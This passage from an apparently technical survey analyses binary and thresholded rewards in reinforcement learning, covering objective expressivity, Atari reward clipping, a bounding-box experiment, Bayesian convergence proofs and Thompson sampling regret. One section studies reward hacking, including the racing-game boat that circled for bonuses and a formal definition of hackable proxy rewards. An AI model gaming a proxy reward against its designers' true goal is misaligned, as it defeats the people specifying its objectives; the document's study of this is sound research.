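| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The agent should choose the risky move after scoring 0 points and the safe move after scoring 2, which wins with probability 0.7. If its rewards are the points themselves, it always plays safe, because the safe move's 2 points exceed the risky move's average of 1.6. It then wins only half the time. Changing the rewards for the two moves does not help, because a Markov reward that depends only on the round and the move favours the same move after either score, or favours neither.

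A single bit at the end, equal to 1 if the total is at least 4, solves the problem. Its expected value is the chance of winning, so it ranks every policy correctly. The bit has only two possible values, but it depends on the total, unlike the reward for a single move. Similarly, a bit each evening that equals 1 if the patient received exactly one pill that day expresses the pill task.

The designer can turn such a bit back into a Markov reward by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. If the state of the game includes the score, the final bit depends only on the last step. But this adds states. A game of 100 rounds with 0 to 4 points each has 401 possible totals, so the number of states could grow by a factor of about 400. The agent also has to see or remember the score to play well, however its reward is computed.

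Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating a goal by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Three of them show how much depends on what receives a score:

| What receives a score | A goal this can express | A goal this cannot express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step, with the scores discounted and added | Reach the exit as fast as possible | Exactly one pill a day |
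| Each trajectory as a whole | Exactly one pill a day | Succeed with probability at least 1/2, with no credit for more |
| The probabilities of all trajectories taken together | Succeed with probability at least 1/2, with no credit for more | Absolute priority for one objective over another |

Each row can express everything the rows above it can. Even the last row cannot express absolute priority, because when both objectives vary continuously, no assignment of single numbers reproduces the ranking. The comparison covers only policies that depend solely on the current state, so some results might change for agents with memory.

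A fixed yes-or-no verdict on each trajectory does not fit neatly into this order. Subramani and colleagues study verdicts written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually leaves the room". Under this verdict, an agent that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step scores 1, because it is certain to leave eventually, and an agent that never leaves scores 0. A discounted Markov reward cannot separate the two so sharply, because a tiny change in a policy changes the policy's value only slightly. But a fixed verdict has only two values, so it cannot put three individual trajectories in strict order, whereas a random bit can if its chance of being 1 depends on the trajectory.

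Subramani and colleagues also show that a single number per step can carry all the information such scores require. With suitable rewards, every trajectory has a different return, so some function of the return can recover the trajectory and give it any score. Markov rewards are therefore limited by the rule that the agent maximises the expected sum, and finer rewards do not change that rule.

Even when each bit scores a whole history, the agent still maximises the average score, so the bits cannot express a goal about probabilities themselves. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking a cup on at most 5% of its trips. A single trip shows whether a cup broke, but not how often cups break under the robot's policy. With two bits per trip, one for a delivery and one for a broken cup, the robot could estimate both rates. But it would have to maximise the delivery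 rate while keeping the breakage rate at or below 5%, instead of adding the two bits into a single reward.

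## Whether the bit is drawn by chance or set by a threshold

Nearly every result so far in favour of binary rewards depends on random rounding. A threshold needs no coin, but it gives the agent a different goal. With random rounding, the average bit equals the expected reward, as the earlier proof showed. With a threshold *c*, the average bit is

$$P(r \geq c)$$

so the agent tries to reach *c* as often as possible.

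### A sure 0.6 or a coin toss

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.6, while option B gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. A is better on average, with 0.6 against 0.5.

| How the bit is produced | Average bit for A | Average bit for B | Preferred option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random rounding | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

An agent trained with the threshold of 0.7 never receives a 1 for A, so it learns to choose B, and more training only strengthens that preference. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. If the reward measures how well a machine part fits, and parts below 0.7 are useless, the bit represents the goal better than the original number did.

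Any threshold up to 0.6 favours A by 0.5, and any higher threshold favours B by 0.5. Since random rounding is equivalent to a uniformly drawn threshold, as explained earlier, A leads by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is the difference between the expected rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses the general form of this fact for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 P(r > \tau)\, d\tau$$

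A fixed threshold keeps only one point of the curve under the integral.

### When a threshold does no harm

In a one-step choice, a threshold is harmless if the rewards take only two values, *l* and *h*, and the threshold lies above *l* and no higher than *h*. The average bit is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r] - l}{h - l}$$

which only rescales the expected reward, so all options keep their ranks.

With more than two values, the best option ranks first or ties for first under every threshold if it is at least as likely as every other option to reach each level. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. For example, an option that yields 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chance dominates one that yields 0.3 or 0.8 with equal chance. No threshold ranks the second option higher, but a threshold of 0.5 makes them tie, since each reaches 0.5 half the time. To avoid ties, the designer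 has to choose a threshold that the best option is more likely than any other to reach.

A designer who doesn't know where the threshold will be needs the best option to dominate the others. If another option is more likely to reach some level, a threshold at that level ranks it above the best one, just as a threshold of 0.7 ranks B above A. Dominance also guarantees only that the best option ranks first. If a third option always yielded 1, it would dominate both A and B, but a threshold of 0.7 would still rank B above A, which would matter whenever the third option was unavailable.

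### When rewards add up

These conditions are not enough for sequences of choices, because the agent adds up its bits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* has an example with a robot that can clean any of three rooms. The attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the robot receives 1 for each room, as it would with a threshold of 1, its total reward is the number of rooms it cleans. This reverses no preference, since any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together. The robot would still prefer the attic and the bedroom, because it receives 2 for them and only 1 for the kitchen.

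Each room's reward is certain, so a threshold could never reverse a choice between single rooms. The reversal occurs because two small successes can total more than one large success in bits but not in rewards.

The condition about two values carries over to sequences only if the same two values apply everywhere. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the second gives 0.6 with probability 0.7, and both give 0 otherwise. Each room has only two possible rewards, and the first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.42. A threshold of 0.5 turns both 1 and 0.6 into 1, which changes the averages to 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent enters the wrong room. Even with the same two values everywhere, the lower one must be 0 if episodes differ in length, because adding a constant to every reward can then change the agent's goal, as it did in the maze.

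Dominance fails in sequences when the action with the better immediate reward leads to a worse situation. The designer can avoid this by comparing whole policies by their total return and applying a single threshold to that total. Choosing between policies is then a one-step choice, subject to the same conditions as before.

### Merging policies without reversing them

A threshold usually loses some distinctions, but a designer may accept that if it never reverses a preference. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) studies when a reward can lose distinctions without reversing any preference. The paper is about reward hacking, in which an agent pursues an imperfect substitute for the true reward and does badly by the true one. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses instead of following the track.

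Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the substitute. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The substitute is a simplification if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. Both definitions depend on the environment and on which policies the agent may use. A reward that makes all policies equal is a trivial simplification.

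In the choice between A and B, a threshold of 0.7 makes the rewards hackable. A threshold of 0.5 does not, but it isn't a simplification either. It gives the outcomes 0.6 and 1 the same bit but creates no ties between policies, because choosing A more often still raises both the average reward and the average bit.

Now add an option C that always pays 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, C and A both have an average bit of 1, while B still has 0.5. If the agent must pick one option outright, the thresholded bit is a simplification of the payoffs, because C and A tie and both stay ahead of B.

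Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite MDP allows all stochastic policies, two rewards that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it scores every policy the same. So if a reward scores some policies equally that another reward distinguishes, but still distinguishes others, the two rewards must rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

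Their argument is easiest to follow for an agent that may choose between whole policies by chance. In the example, C is a best policy and B the worst under both rewards. By average reward, A is as good as a mixture that picks C 25% of the time and B otherwise. By average bit, A is as good as picking C all the time. A mixture halfway between these, which picks C 62.5% of the time, has an average reward of 0.75, above A's 0.6, but an average bit of 0.81, below A's 1. Such a reversal exists whenever a policy is as good as one mixture under the first reward and a different mixture under the second. If every policy is as good as the same mixture under both, the rankings are identical.

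The threshold can reverse the order of two policies even when both are nearly optimal and nearly deterministic. Choosing C 90% of the time and A otherwise gives an average reward of 0.87 and an average bit of 1. Choosing C 95% of the time and B otherwise gives a higher average reward, 0.88, but a lower average bit, 0.975. Random rounding avoids this problem under the theorem because it preserves the entire ranking.

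Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues state that for any such set with at least two different policies, some non-trivial reward avoids reversals without reproducing the original ranking. This fails when the set contains only A and B, because merging them ties every policy and makes the reward trivial. Merging can also be difficult in larger sets. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, any reward that ties three of the four deterministic policies ties all four.

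The theorem is a weak guide to how much harm a threshold does in practice. In the last example, the loss from the reversal is only 0.01, and an agent may never encounter the policies involved during training. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and suggest counting only reversals above a certain size. They also cite an experiment in which hand-made substitute rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so reward hacking is common but not inevitable.

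However, the definition allows ties. An agent that always chooses A gets the highest possible average bit, so it has no reason to switch to C and loses 0.3 per step, even though there is no reversal.

### A threshold can sharpen a preference

The threshold of 0.5 widens A's lead over B in success rate from 0.1 to 0.5, which can help a learner. Russo analyses this effect for success conditioning, the method that imitates successful attempts. Suppose a policy chooses A and B equally often, for an average reward of 0.55. Random labels that match the expected reward raise A's share to 0.6/1.1, or about 55%, and the average reward by 0.0045. Labels from a threshold of 0.5 raise A's share to two thirds and the average reward by 0.0167, almost four times as much. With a threshold of 0.7, only B ever succeeds, so the new policy always chooses B and the average reward falls by 0.05.

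Russo proves that the gain with a threshold, divided by the gain with the random labels, is

$$\frac{\text{relative spread of success rates}}{\text{relative spread of expected rewards}} \times \text{correlation between the two}$$

where relative spread is the standard deviation across the policy's actions divided by the mean. In the example, the relative spread is 0.09 for the expected rewards, 0.33 for the success rates with a threshold of 0.5, and 1 with a threshold of 0.7. The higher threshold separates the options more sharply, but the correlation is then −1, so the policy moves in the wrong direction.

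Russo also describes a bandit with 100 arms. One arm gives a reward of about 0.9 fairly reliably. The others average 0.5, with most of their rewards close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds improve the policy much more than the random labels do, but very high ones make it worse. If all 99 ordinary arms had a typical shape from Russo's range, the random labels would raise the probability of choosing the good arm from 1% to about 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 would raise it to about 3%, but a threshold of 0.99 would lower it to about 0.2%, because the good arm rarely gives a reward that high and the ordinary arms often do. A designer can therefore benefit from a threshold only if she can tell roughly how high the good options' rewards are.

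### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The best-known coarse rewards come from Atari video games, which researchers use to test learning programs. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a neural network, later known as DQN, that learned seven games with the same settings. During training, the researchers used a form of reward clipping, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaving 0 unchanged. In a game that only awards points, this amounts to a threshold just above zero.

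The games' scores differ greatly in size, and clipping the rewards let the researchers use one learning rate for all the games. They warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores, not how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1.

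Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values that the network learns to predict. It keeps a running average and spread of these values, subtracts the average and divides by the spread. Whenever the average or spread changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in game points stay the same. This keeps the numbers inside the network manageable without changing the goal. Without the scaling, doubling the target values would quadruple the updates to the lower layers.

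Van Hasselt and colleagues trained the same algorithm on 57 games with clipping and with Pop-Art. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 games. Its scores relative to human players were 34 percentage points higher on average, but the median difference was only 0.4 points. Scores on individual games changed much more, rising dramatically in Centipede and Gopher and falling substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets.

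In Time Pilot, the clipped agent shot at everything that moved. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level, but it scored less in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping happened to help such a short-sighted agent by encouraging a safer strategy, but this does not show that the game rewards the number of successes.

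Clipping suits many Atari games because scoring often is a good way to score highly. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes this point and reports a higher mean score with clipping than with the other methods it compares. Clipping works badly in games such as Pitfall, where penalties can be as small as −1 and treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points. A route with ten −1 penalties and a 2,000-point treasure earns 1,990 points, but −9 after clipping, which is worse than the 0 earned by doing nothing. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that clipping made learning nearly impossible in Pitfall, and that multiplying all rewards by 0.001 solved the problem.

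Clipping rewards had mainly made up for poor scaling, which Pop-Art can now handle without clipping. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one network on all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without Pop-Art, the baseline barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed near 0% without it.

Another replacement compresses the predicted values. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the function as

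$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z$$

where ε is a small constant. Ignoring ε, 25 becomes about 4 and 1,600 becomes 39, so a ghost still counts for much more than a pellet. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this method did better than Pop-Art and became the main way of handling full Atari rewards. It can still change the goal when outcomes are random. An agent that averages compressed values prefers a sure 600 points, worth about 23.5, to an even chance of 1,400 or nothing, worth about 18.2, although the gamble has the higher average score.

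Researchers still clip rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports their scores in the game's original points. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) objects that rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different game states, so clipping both to 1 also hides information about the game.

### Cutting a score at 0.5 or 0.75

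The Atari comparisons change the scale of the learning problem along with the reward. A recent experiment in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to isolating the effect of a threshold. As described earlier, a model draws a box around an object in a photograph, and its reward is the overlap with the correct box. The model is a standard image network with four outputs, which set the position, width and height of the box. Each output has 50 possible values, so the model chooses among 6.25 million boxes.

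The researchers trained one version on the continuous overlap score, one on a bit that was 1 if the overlap exceeded 0.5, and one on a bit with a threshold of 0.75. The versions with bits maximised the logarithm of the probability of success. The continuous version used the new method, TailRL, which averages this logarithm over all thresholds:

$$\int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\, d\tau$$

If rewards are only 0 or 1, *P*(*r* > τ) is the same at every threshold below 1, so the two methods are the same. All versions therefore used the same learning principle, and the researchers kept the other settings fixed. They repeated the comparison with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 sampled boxes per image.

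They then took the model's preferred box for each image in a separate test set and measured how often its overlap exceeded three levels:

| Reward used in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous overlap | about 78% | about 63% | about 39% |
| Bit with threshold 0.75 | about 78% | about 63% | 24% |
| Bit with threshold 0.5 | about 78% | 30% | 2% |

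Each bit was as good as the full score at its own threshold and worse above it. The bit with a threshold of 0.5 therefore works as well as the full score for a user who needs only that much overlap, but is almost useless for one who needs 0.9. Sampling more boxes per image did not fix this, because all boxes above the threshold still earned the same reward.

The binary reward with a threshold of 0.75 matched the one with a threshold of 0.5 even when results were measured at 0.5, since any box that passes 0.75 also passes 0.5. A much stricter threshold might not do as well, because a model might almost never reach it at first.

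The loss in the table fits merging better than reversal. The bit never gives a worse box a higher reward than a better one, but it also gives no extra reward for improving a box that already passes. Reversals are possible between models that draw boxes at random. With a threshold of 0.5, a model whose overlap is always 0.55 earns a higher average reward than one whose overlap is 0.95 nine times in ten and 0.45 otherwise, although the second model's average overlap is 0.9.

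The continuous version does not maximise the average overlap either. For A and B, the TailRL objective is highest when the agent chooses B 80% of the time, because only B ever gives a reward above 0.6. In a related comparison, GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that do aim to maximise the average reward, received the same continuous scores but did worse with 1,024 boxes per image than TailRL did with 16. Keeping the full score therefore did not guarantee a good result, and how the learner used it also mattered.

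The experiment covers one task and comes from the researchers who proposed TailRL. It also has no version with random rounding, which would have kept the average overlap as the goal but given the model a noisier training signal.

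## What a learning agent loses when it sees only bits

Random rounding keeps an agent's goal intact but makes its rewards noisier, which matters if the agent must learn from its rewards which actions are good. Catt proves that such an agent's predictions still become accurate when its rewards are bits, but the agent can lose a lot of reward before then. One can calculate this loss in simple bandits.

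### The Bayesian mixture

A Bayesian agent starts with a class of environments that it considers possible and gives each environment ν a positive weight *w*(ν), with all weights adding up to at most 1. It predicts with the weighted average of them all, the Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

Here ν(*h*) is the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards in the history *h* if the agent takes the actions in *h*. Environments that gave a high probability to what happened get more weight in later predictions. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent of this kind that considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below. No computer could run AIXI, but the same mathematics applies to an agent that considers only two environments.

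None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any one of them. If μ is the true environment, then for every history

$$\xi(h) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(h)$$

This property is called dominance. What matters is that the constant *w*(μ) stays the same however long the history becomes.

Dominance forces the predictions to improve. One can measure the error of a prediction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is the average logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. It is zero only if the two agree. If $D_i$ is the error at step *i*, the errors over a history add up to

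$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[D_i] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(h_{1:t})}{\xi(h_{1:t})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The right-hand side does not grow with *t*, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the agent gave the true environment a weight of 1/1000, its total error over an infinite life is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. Each time the agent gives a 50% chance to an event whose true chance is 60%, it adds 0.020 to this total, so on average it can be that far off on at most about 340 steps.

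### The theorems for binary rewards

Catt carries dominance over to bits in three results. The first concerns an agent whose mixture contains only environments with rewards of 0 and 1. For every original environment μ, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that

$$\xi_{\text{bin}}(\langle h\rangle) > c\,\mu(h)$$

for every history *h*, where ⟨*h*⟩ is the history with its rewards turned into bits. The second result is a lemma about the order of operations: rounding the mixture gives the same predictions as mixing the rounded environments, if each binary environment gets the combined weight of all the originals that round to it. For example, the steady 0.6 and the even chance of 0.2 or 1.0 from the first section round to the same coin, so their weights add up. From these two results Catt concludes that the rounded mixture dominates every binary environment as well.

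The proof of the first result has a gap. It constructs a separate binary environment for each possible string of rewards, one that matches μ along that string and nowhere else. The mixture then gives ⟨*h*⟩ at least μ(*h*) times the weight of the environment for the rewards in *h*. But a longer history has a different string of rewards, and therefore a different environment with a different weight. Catt sets *c* to the supremum of these weights, but the inequality requires a positive lower bound on them. No such bound exists for infinitely many environments if their weights add up to at most 1.

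The result is still true, and a shorter argument proves it for any fixed rule such as a threshold. For a history *x* of actions, observations and bits, add up the probabilities of all the original histories that turn into *x*:

$$\mu_b(x) = \sum_{h:\,\langle h\rangle = x} \mu(h)$$

This defines a single binary environment. The possible continuations of *x* never have a higher total probability than *x* itself, and the sum has finitely many terms because there are finitely many rewards, so a program that approximates μ can also approximate $\mu_b$. The environment $\mu_b$ therefore has a weight of its own in the binary mixture, which does not depend on the history, and

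$$\xi_{\text{bin}}(\langle h\rangle) \ge w(\mu_b)\,\mu_b(\langle h\rangle) \ge w(\mu_b)\,\mu(h)$$

The first of these inequalities makes predictions converge, but Catt's inequality is too weak to do so. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.6 or 1 with equal probability, and a threshold of 0.5 turns both into 1. After *t* steps, each possible reward history has probability 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. A predictor that always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 also assigns probability 2<sup>−*t*</sup> to the bits so far. It satisfies Catt's inequality with *c* = 1/2 but never learns that the bit is always 1. The sum $\mu_b$ assigns this string of ones probability 1, so a mixture that dominates $\mu_b$ must learn to predict ones.

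The argument also covers random rounding if one multiplies each μ(*h*) by the probability that the rewards in *h* produce the bits in *x*, and then sums over every *h* with the same actions and observations as *x*.

The lemma has a different problem, which comes from rounding one step at a time. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to environment A, which always pays 0.9, and environment B, which pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the first bit is 1, the next one should be 1 with probability

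$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.5^2}{0.9 + 0.5} \approx 0.76$$

Taken literally, Catt's formula treats the first bit as a true reward, as in the button game. Since A never gives a reward of 1, the formula eliminates A and assigns a probability of 0.5 at every later step, even if A is the true environment. Rounding the probabilities of whole histories, as in the argument above, avoids this. The lemma then holds because both sides are the same weighted sum.

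The final theorem still holds for AIXI's class despite the mistake, because that class already includes every binary environment and rounding cannot lower the probability of a history whose rewards are all 0 or 1. The mistake does matter for small classes like the one with A and B, which Catt also means to cover.

### What convergence leaves open

Catt summarizes these results as showing that an agent with binary rewards can learn just as well as one with any other rewards, and that the choice of rewards doesn't affect its performance in the limit. This claim goes further than the theorems, which are about how well the agent predicts its bits.

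An agent that sees only bits is not guaranteed to learn as fast as one that sees the original rewards. The limit on its total error is no higher, since a rounded environment has at least the weight of the original, but the agent can take far longer to reach that limit. Suppose an arm always gives a reward of 0.6 and the limit is 6.9. If the agent sees the reward, each time it gives 0.6 only a 50% chance adds 0.69 to its error, so this can happen at most nine times. If it sees only bits, the true chance of a 1 is 60%, and the agent could keep giving it a 50% chance for 340 steps.

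Convergence also applies only to what the agent does. If it never tries an action, it can remain wrong about that action forever, whether it sees bits or numbers. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a sure reward of 21, while crawling to a neighbouring bush reduces its reward by 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily, its best plan is to stay, so it predicts its meals perfectly but never learns what is in the bush. Lidayan and colleagues point out that even an agent that explores optimally, given its initial beliefs, may explore too little to find the best policy.

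Catt's thesis also contains a remedy for this, developed with Michael Cohen and others. Their agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it never stops exploring. In any computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1, as long as the agent does not become ever more farsighted. If Inq saw only bits, it would approach the best value possible with bits, which can be much lower. In an endless series of the three-button games described earlier, even an agent with perfect predictions would win only two thirds of the time.

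The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares Inq only with the best Inq can still do from its current situation. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives 0 from then on also satisfies the guarantee, since no policy could do better after that.

### Two moves with an unknown arm

Learning speed matters most when the agent has little time. Suppose the agent has two moves and chooses between two arms on each. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other also gives a fixed reward, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent does not know which.

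If the agent sees its rewards, it should start with the unknown arm. This earns 0.5 on average and reveals what the arm pays. On the second move, the agent stays if the arm paid 0.6 and switches to the known arm if it paid 0.4, earning 0.55 on average.

If the agent sees a random bit instead, it should still start with the unknown arm, but it learns much less. After a 1, the chance that this is the better kind of arm rises from 50% to 60%, and its expected reward becomes

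$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

so the agent should stay. After a 0, the expected reward is 0.48, and the agent should switch to the known arm and earn 0.5. The two bits are equally likely, so the second move earns 0.51 on average.

| What the agent learns from its first move | First move | Second move | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full reward | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| A random bit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
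| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Seeing the reward is worth 0.05 to the agent, and seeing the bit is worth a fifth of that.

The totals come in this order because rounding can never raise the best value a Bayesian agent can attain, whatever its initial beliefs. A mixture of possible environments behaves like a single environment with a hidden part, so the earlier argument about withheld information also applies to learning agents.

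Seeing only bits can also make an agent stop exploring. If the known arm gives a reward of 0.51 per pull, pulling it twice gives 1.02. An agent that sees rewards should still try the unknown arm first, because its expected total is then 0.5 + 0.555 = 1.055. For an agent that sees only bits, trying the unknown arm first gives an expected total of only 0.5 + 0.515 = 1.015, so it should pull the known arm both times.

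With a threshold of 0.5, one pull of the unknown arm would reveal whether it pays 0.6 or 0.4, since 0.6 becomes 1 and 0.4 becomes 0. But if the known arm pays 0.5, its rewards also become 1. An agent that maximizes the number of ones can collect two by pulling the known arm twice, so it has no reason to try the unknown arm.

### Uncertainty that an average can hide

Bayesian regret is how much less reward a learner gets than an agent that knows the true environment from the start, averaged over the learner's initial beliefs. In the original two-move problem, the informed agent gets 1.2 if the unknown arm gives 0.6 and 1.0 if it gives 0.4, which averages to 1.1. The regret is 0.05 for the best learner that sees rewards, 0.09 for the best learner that sees only bits, and 0.10 for one that learns nothing.

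*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that replacing rewards with ones that have the right average can change these comparisons, depending on what one averages over. The paper studies agents that do not see their rewards directly. One can replace each hidden reward with the reward the agent should expect, given its beliefs and observations. This preserves every policy's expected utility but can change the Bayesian regret.

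In Kosoy's example the agent starts in a state worth 1/2. After that, one of two actions always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent does not know which is which, considers both possibilities equally likely, and can never find out, because all three states look the same. Whatever it does, it should expect a reward of 1/2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 5 under either description. If one uses the expected rewards, an informed agent also gets 5 and the regret is 0. With the true rewards, an informed agent gets

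$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 9.5$$

and the regret is 4.5.

The same thing happens in the two-move problem if the agent sees no rewards. Replacing the unknown arm's reward with its expected value of 0.5 makes both arms look identical, so the calculation no longer includes the regret of 0.10, even though the agent has learned nothing.

Random rounding does not have this effect in bandits. It averages over the coin tosses but leaves the uncertainty about the environment in place: an arm that pays 0.6 produces a 1 with probability 0.6, not 0.5. The informed agent therefore keeps its expected total of 1.1, and any learner that acts on bits has the same regret whether we calculate it from the bits or the true rewards. However, the lowest regret that a learner can achieve rises from 0.05 to 0.09.

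### Thompson sampling with coin flips

Some bandit algorithms deliberately discard the full reward. The best-known case is Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the arm's average reward. At each step it draws one random value from every distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide distribution that sometimes produces a high draw, so the algorithm still pulls it occasionally.

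Rewards of 0 and 1 make this easy because the algorithm only has to count each arm's successes *S* and failures *F*. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, its belief about an arm's success rate is always a Beta(*S* + 1, *F* + 1) distribution, whose mean is (*S* + 1)/(*S* + *F* + 2). Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the same model, with one success rate for each state and action, as the simplest way for a Bayesian agent to learn unknown rewards in an MDP. They note that many problems have real-valued rewards and need more complex models.

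Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, extended the two counters to any rewards between 0 and 1. After each pull, the algorithm records a success with probability equal to the reward, and a failure otherwise. This random rounding preserves each arm's average, so the counters develop exactly as they would in a bandit with rewards of 0 and 1 and the same averages, and every regret bound for such bandits also applies to the general case. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends the same rounding in a footnote.

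With this reduction, Agrawal and Goyal only had to analyse zeros and ones. They gave the first proof that the expected regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pulls *T*. For two arms whose averages differ by Δ, it is of order

$$\frac{\ln T}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\Delta^3}$$

at most. But the equivalence that makes the proof so short also means that the algorithm gains nothing from steady rewards. An arm that always pays 0.5 is as hard for it to judge as a fair coin.

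### The price in regret

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had already worked out how low regret can go when rewards are 0 or 1. Their bound applies to any algorithm that does reasonably well in every bandit of this kind, which excludes one that always pulls the first arm and is sometimes lucky. For large *T*, the regret is at least about

$$\left[\sum_{i} \frac{\Delta_i}{D(\mu_i\,\|\,\mu^*)}\right]\ln T$$

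where the sum runs over the inferior arms, $\mu_i$ is an arm's success rate, $\mu^*$ is the best arm's, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference. The divergence *D* measures how much evidence each pull provides, on average, that the arm is not as good as the best one. If *D* is small, the algorithm needs many pulls to be sure. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that Thompson sampling reaches this bound for rewards of 0 and 1, and Agrawal and Goyal, in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, soon gave another proof.

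Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0.6. After random rounding they are coins with these probabilities of heads, so

$$D(0.5\,\|\,0.6) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204$$

and the regret is about 0.1/0.0204 × ln *T*, or 4.9 ln *T*.

Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis extended the bound to other kinds of rewards. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Uniform Bandits* (2015) gives their constant as

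$$\sum_{i} \frac{\Delta_i}{\inf\{D(f_i\,\|\,g) : \mu(g) \ge \mu^*\}}$$

where $f_i$ is the arm's true reward distribution and *g* ranges over all the distributions the learner considers possible whose average is at least as high as the best arm's. The infimum picks out the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

A learner that sees full rewards may consider any reward distribution between 0 and 1 possible. The worse arm has always paid 0.5 so far, but it could still match the other arm's average of 0.6 if it occasionally paid more. The alternative that is hardest to detect pays 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Such an arm would produce *n* rewards of 0.5 in a row with probability 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, so the divergence is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.223. The regret is therefore about 0.1/0.223 × ln *T*, or 0.45 ln *T*.

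Seeing only bits thus makes the unavoidable regret eleven times as large. Over 10,000 pulls, the formulas give a regret of about 45 with bits and 4 with full rewards, or roughly 450 and 41 pulls of the worse arm.

The difference is smaller if the rewards are already noisy. In the next table, the worse arm's average stays at 0.5 and the better arm's at 0.6, and only how much the worse arm's rewards vary changes.

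| Rewards of the worse arm | Alternative that is hardest to rule out | Regret with full rewards | Regret with bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 with probability 0.8, otherwise 1 | 0.45 ln *T* | 4.9 ln *T* |
| 0.25 or 0.75, equally often | 0.75 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0.25 | 1.15 ln *T* | 4.9 ln *T* |
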